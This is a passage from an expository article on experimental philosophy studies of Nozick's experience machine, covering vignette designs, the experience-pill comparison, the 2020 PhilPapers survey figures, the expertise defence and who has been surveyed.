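Let *p* be the probability someone assigns to reality being good in itself, *v* the amount it would then add to Boris's well-being, and *d* the value of any extra pleasure in the machine. That person should recommend reality if *p* × *v* is greater than *d*. In Cosker-Rowland's story *d* is zero, so any probability above zero is enough. A hedonist who is 99% sure of her theory should therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks hedonism is absurd, rather than choosing at random, as the expectation of an even split assumes.

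Weijers and Nicholls show that the same method would refute other theories just as easily. One such theory holds that only satisfying our desires makes life go well. Given two lives with equal desire satisfaction, one very happy and the other very unhappy, even a staunch believer in this theory ought to choose the happy one, in case happiness matters too. If that choice counted as a refutation, almost every theory of well-being could be refuted the same way.

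The written explanations are the best evidence in Cosker-Rowland's study that her participants were not mostly cautious hedonists. Someone who picked reality just to be safe would probably mention reality, since it is the only difference between the lives, but "it matters in itself" is a stronger claim than "why not?". The explanations were still given after the fact, and they have all the weaknesses of the students' explanations in 2012.

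Weijers and Nicholls also direct the objection at Lin, where it is less convincing. They treat choosing a life and judging it to be better as effectively the same in most cases. But a person who is 99% sure of hedonism can sensibly choose the real life for safety while believing that the two lives are almost certainly equal. If asked which is better, she should say "probably neither". Cosker-Rowland asked what it would be best for Boris to do, which encourages respondents to play safe much more than Lin's question does.

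As a better test, Weijers and Nicholls propose describing two people whose lives are very different from the participants' own. One spends his whole life in a perfectly working machine and has very positive experiences. The other lives in reality and has only slightly positive experiences. Participants rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person living it, so they can give both the same score. Weijers and Nicholls write that it is reasonable to believe hedonism is false unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher.

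The 2018 test sets a much harder standard for hedonism than the one Weijers used earlier, because it requires nearly everyone to prefer the more pleasant life. A 55% majority for the machine would fail it, even though his 2014 article treated that result as favouring neither side. Such a nearly even split also fails to support Nozick's argument, which needs nearly everyone to reject the more pleasant life. Neither requirement is obviously the right one.

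The formula also suggests a vignette between the two that Weijers and Cosker-Rowland used, in which the machine offers Boris slightly more pleasure, rather than vastly more or the same amount. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that reality matters should give it up for any extra pleasure worth more than a twentieth of the value reality would add if it mattered. The vignette would therefore separate hedonists with small doubts from people who value reality a good deal.

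In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018), Chad Stevenson takes the idea of a trade-off further. He argues that people who answer these questions are calculating what Boris, or they themselves, would gain and lose, rather than reporting a direct intuition about what is valuable. This would explain why the answers vary so much between vignettes, since each vignette changes the gains and losses. It would also mean that choosing the machine doesn't show indifference to reality, just as taking a better-paid job in another city doesn't show indifference to one's friends.

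Stevenson also complains that the surveys by De Brigard and Weijers forced people to pick the machine or reality. Participants couldn't say that they didn't know, how hard they found the choice or how sure they were of it. One of the reviewers of his article replied that they could have written a third answer on the form, or explained their indecision where Weijers asked for reasons. Some might have, but few people add their own answers to a questionnaire. The forced choice therefore doesn't show whether a 55 to 45 split came from two groups with firm convictions or from students who found it a close call.

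### A pill instead of a machine

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested Nozick's prediction with a short version of his scenario and compared it with less artificial and less disruptive offers. One was an "experience pill", which provides the pleasure without putting anyone in a tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill.

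The 29% is well above the 16% of Weijers's students who accepted Nozick's machine. Both are clear minorities, but the surveys differed in wording and participants, so a difference of a few percentage points in any of them means little.

The 24-point rise for the pill is harder to interpret, because swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank with electrodes on one's head, and the pill also leaves people in the real world. Buscicchi compares it to amphetamines or cocaine, which, unlike LSD, change how a person feels without replacing what she perceives. Someone who takes the pill keeps her actual friends and job but enjoys them more. Buscicchi therefore thinks the pill tests whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances, and that we shouldn't compare the results with those for the machine.

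He is right that the pill doesn't set pleasure against contact with reality, which is why the comparison is informative. If a concern for reality were the only thing keeping people out of the machine, nearly everyone should take a pill that keeps them in contact with reality, but 47% refused it. Some may have worried about addiction or side effects, which would be imaginative resistance again. Others may share Yudkowsky's attitude to Greg Stock's pills and want joy to come from something worth being joyful about. Either motive could also make people refuse the machine, so some of the 71% who turned it down probably had reasons unrelated to whether its world was real.

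The higher figure for the pill doesn't support hedonism much either, because a person who values both pleasure and reality has as much reason as a hedonist to accept more pleasure when she can keep her real life. Hindriks and Douven also described a pill that improves overall functioning. Its appeal is even less specific to hedonists, since people who function better can achieve more and look after their friends better. To find out how much the tank and the wires matter, researchers would need to ask about a pill that sends people into the same illusory life as Nozick's machine. Both offers would then take away the same contact with reality, so any difference in the answers would come from the equipment.

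## What philosophers answered, and who has not been asked (2018 to 2026)

Weijers's list of 28 scholars showed what some philosophers had published about the machine. In the autumn of 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers more widely whether they would enter it, as part of their second survey for PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical writing. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that they invited 7,685 philosophers and that 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In six English-speaking countries they invited the regular staff of philosophy departments with at least four members. Elsewhere they invited only philosophers who had published in English.

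"Experience machine (would you enter?)" was one of 40 questions that went to everyone surveyed. Of those who answered, 219 said yes, 1,262 said no and about 160 gave some other answer. The question was new in 2020, so the survey cannot show whether philosophers changed their minds after De Brigard and Weijers published their studies.

A respondent could either "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the published figures add the two together. The yes votes therefore include philosophers who are only mildly inclined to enter. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers*, the organizers said that people could also answer that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. The headline percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* leave out 143 people who skipped the question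 or said they didn't know the issue well enough. The choice of whom to count makes some difference:

| Who counts | Yes | No | Other answer or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave an answer | 13.3% | 76.9% | 9.8% |
| All 1,785 respondents | 12.3% | 70.7% | 17.0% |
| All 1,785, corrected for gender and specialism | 13.0% | 68.3% | 18.7% |
| Only those who said yes or no | 14.8% | 85.2% | |

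Metaphysicians and epistemologists were over-represented among respondents by about half, and women were under-represented by about a quarter. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by giving more weight to the groups that had responded less, which barely changed the result. They could not correct for differences they couldn't measure, such as a distaste for surveys of this kind. One reader of the draft questions wrote on Daily Nous that he would refuse to answer, because philosophy doesn't reduce to multiple choice. Nobody knows how the 77% who didn't complete the survey would have answered the question about the experience machine.

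### What "would you enter?" leaves open

The question in the draft on Daily Nous was "is it rational to enter?" Bourget and Chalmers replaced it with "would you enter?" because that was Nozick's original question, and they left readers to fill in the details of the machine. In *Editors' thoughts*, they wonder whether they should have kept the draft wording.

A philosopher might think it rational to enter and still hold back out of fear or habit. Another might refuse on moral grounds unrelated to her own well-being. Buscicchi explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure as possible for everyone, should usually stay out, because she could bring about more bliss by persuading two or more other people to enter than by entering herself. Even a convinced hedonist can therefore answer no. The draft wording would have dealt with fear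 and habit, but not with moral reasons. To exclude those, the survey would have had to ask which life is best for the person living it, as Weijers did with his online workers.

The survey question adds to the uncertainty by leaving out the details. Someone who remembers the 1974 passage may imagine two years at a time in the tank, while someone who remembers the 1989 book will imagine a lifetime. The question also didn't tell respondents to ignore their families. Some may even have been thinking of *The Matrix*, a film in which the machines that supply the illusion have enslaved humanity. Buscicchi warns that the film introduces a wish not to be exploited, which plays no part in Nozick's story. The survey is good evidence that most philosophers would turn down the machine as they picture it, but much weaker evidence that they think contact with reality makes a life better for the person living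 it.

Philosophers don't refuse every drastic offer. The survey also asked about immortality ("would you choose it?"). Among the randomly chosen respondents whose required set included the question, 37% said yes and 44% said no, with those who skipped it included in the total. For the machine, the comparable figures are 12% yes and 71% no. Attachment to one's present life might explain the difference, since immortality would let people keep that life and the machine would take it away. A general suspicion of strange offers can't explain so large a difference.

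### Whether the hedonists are the ones who would enter

In a separate question, Bourget and Chalmers asked about theories of well-being. They assigned it to a random sixth of the respondents and let the others answer it if they wished. Of the 967 philosophers who answered, 12.7% favoured "hedonism/experientialism", 18.6% desire satisfaction and 53.2% an objective list. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, and 13 wrote in a hybrid view. The draft question had said just "hedonism", so the longer label may have attracted supporters of other mental-state theories too. Support for hedonism was almost the same in the random sixth as in the whole group, which included the volunteers.

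The totals, 13.3% willing to enter and 12.7% favouring hedonism, don't show whether the same people gave both answers. The correlations between answers offer some evidence. A correlation is 1 when two answers always go together and 0 when they are unrelated. Bourget and Chalmers list the strongest correlations in the survey, down to about 0.35, and none involves the experience machine.

If 13% of philosophers are hedonists and 13% would enter, and we treat both answers as yes or no, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about 43% of the hedonists would enter. The real correlation is apparently lower, so probably fewer than half of them would, and most of the people who would enter are not hedonists. This calculation is rough because the survey also distinguished accepting a view from leaning toward it. Still, it suggests that a philosopher's answer about the machine is a poor predictor of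 her theory of well-being. The utilitarian who stays outside to recruit others, for example, can refuse the machine and still be a hedonist.

Specialists in value theory, the branch of philosophy that includes ethics, were slightly less willing to enter than other philosophers. Among those who said yes or no, 12.9% of the specialists and 16.4% of the others said yes. Bourget and Chalmers looked for such differences on every question in the survey, and with so many comparisons a gap of 3.5 points could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that studying ethics makes people refuse, because people who care a lot about things other than pleasure may be more likely to take up ethics.

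### Whether philosophers judge the case better

Many philosophers think their own judgments about thought experiments deserve more weight than those of students or online workers, a view known as the expertise defence. The best case for it is that judging the experience machine takes skills that philosophers practise. A reader has to accept an outlandish story as told, ignore her duties to other people, and distinguish what is good for someone from what is admirable. Many of the students who refused Nozick's offer failed at this, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

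Giving philosophers' answers extra weight would hardly change the result on Nozick's own question. Of the philosophers who said yes or no, 85% refused, as did 84% of Weijers's first-year students. The two groups answered different wordings, but there is no sign that a career in philosophy changes the answer. Expertise would matter more for the altered versions, where the public's large majority for reality disappears. If philosophers chose reality in every version, and for good reasons, a hedonist could no longer dismiss their refusal as an accident of how Nozick told the story.

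In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (online 2018, print 2019), Guido Löhr compared philosophers with lay people on several versions of the thought experiment, including one about choosing for a stranger. He found that philosophers gave inconsistent answers across versions, and Buscicchi describes philosophers as only slightly more consistent than lay people.

The philosophers were no better than lay people at accepting the story as given. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people resisted what the story stipulated or added things to it. Weijers had found a similar share among his students. One of Löhr's philosophers wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. Löhr admits that sorting reasons this way is somewhat crude, and the 7-point difference is no reason to think philosophers are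 worse at this than other people.

The result on consistency is harder to interpret. A philosopher who refuses the machine herself and recommends it to a stranger may not be contradicting herself. She knows that she wants to finish her book and see her children grow up, but she doesn't know whether he has similar goals. Löhr points out that the story describes the stranger as a typical person, not someone who is suffering. She therefore can't justify her recommendation as a way to relieve his suffering, but a typical person can still care less about reality than she does.

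A cleaner test would change something that clearly shouldn't matter. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a large online study that tried this with lay people and expert moral philosophers. In one scenario, a shark is approaching five swimmers, and the question is worded in terms of either people saved or people killed. Anyone whose judgment depends on the wording has made a mistake, and couldn't defend the change in judgment by pointing to a practical reason such as an unfinished book.

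The PhilPapers Survey contains a similar test, because the order of the questions varied. One question asked whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it would kill one, and another asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 89% would turn the trolley if they saw that question first, but only about 78% would if they had already seen the footbridge question. (One table in the paper swaps these figures, as its text and the next table make clear.) Question order can therefore sway philosophers, but Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other pair with an effect that stood out from chance. That is reassuring about the answers on the machine, but it doesn't show that philosophers are less affected by question order than other people, because there were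 no lay people for comparison.

Miguel Egler and a co-author argue that recent experiments can support the expertise defence in at least one case, so Löhr's result may not extend to every thought experiment. But it is the most direct evidence about the experience machine, and it goes against the defence. Buscicchi adds that democratic equality puts the burden of proof on any group that claims special authority. This is a weak argument, since having equal votes doesn't make people's judgments equally reliable. The burden still falls on philosophers, because Löhr looked for their advantage and found hardly any.

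### The textbook verdict

Unlike lay people, most philosophers learned about the experience machine as students, from textbooks that presented it as the refutation of hedonism. When a survey asks them about it years later, they may remember the verdict instead of thinking about the case again. Buscicchi regards this "textbook consensus" as a likely source of bias, especially among philosophers who don't specialize in the subject.

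The students' answers count against the strongest version of this worry. Beginners refuse Nozick's machine about as often as professors do, so people don't need a textbook to reach that answer. The textbooks are more likely to have affected what philosophers conclude from their refusal. Anyone who learned that the machine disproves hedonism has a reason to reject hedonism, and perhaps to favour an objective list. Nozick's argument may have helped to persuade the 53% who favour such a list, so their view is not independent support for it.

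A commenter on Daily Nous proposed a way to separate the effects of philosophical training from those of familiarity with a question. He suspected that training shows much more in careful reflection and research than in immediate reactions. He would compare academics from similar backgrounds who never studied philosophy, philosophers answering questions they haven't thought through, and philosophers answering questions they have worked on. If only the last group stood out, their judgments might deserve extra weight, but those of the profession as a whole would not. The PhilPapers comparison of value theorists with other philosophers comes closest to this test, and it showed very little difference. But "value theory" also covers many people who have never worked on well-being.

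### Who has been asked

Apart from philosophers, most respondents to these surveys have been students at English-speaking universities or online workers in the United States. Smith's group was more varied. None of the surveys used a nationally representative sample, and none was designed to compare cultures. Buscicchi agrees that it would be interesting to know what the whole world thinks, or to ask an indigenous population that has had no contact with Western philosophy.

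The PhilPapers Survey reached more countries than the others, but about 80% of its respondents worked in the six English-speaking countries, and 56% in the United States alone. Singapore and Hong Kong each had 12 respondents, and South Africa had six. About four in five respondents were men, and a similar share placed themselves in the analytic tradition, to which Nozick belonged. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that they included no questions from non-Western traditions.

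Even within this narrow group, philosophers who worked in the United States were somewhat less likely to be hedonists than those elsewhere. The correlation was weak (−0.14) and concerned the theory of well-being, not the machine. But these philosophers share a profession and publish in the same language, so differences could well be larger between societies that have less in common.

Only 19% of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward theism, far below the share of believers in most countries. Nozick thought that people want contact with a reality deeper than a man-made one, and he gave traditional religious views as an example. If he was right, a more religious sample might refuse to plug in even more often. They might also refuse because they care about a relationship with God, rather than about living among real people and events.

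None of the surveys focused on people whose lives are painful, either. Buscicchi suspects that how anyone weighs pleasure against reality depends on their circumstances, and thinks it reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression to want to plug in. Students and professors at well-funded universities usually give up less pleasure by refusing than such a person would. Their answers may show how much people with fairly good lives value reality.

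The answers may also depend on when people gave them. The PhilPapers Survey, the most recent of these surveys to include a question about the machine itself, closed in November 2020. Buscicchi expects virtual reality to make Nozick's story seem less fantastic, and thinks most people may one day no longer choose reality. Greater familiarity could reduce people's fear of the equipment without changing what they value, so if a future survey found more people willing to enter, researchers would still need to ask them why.
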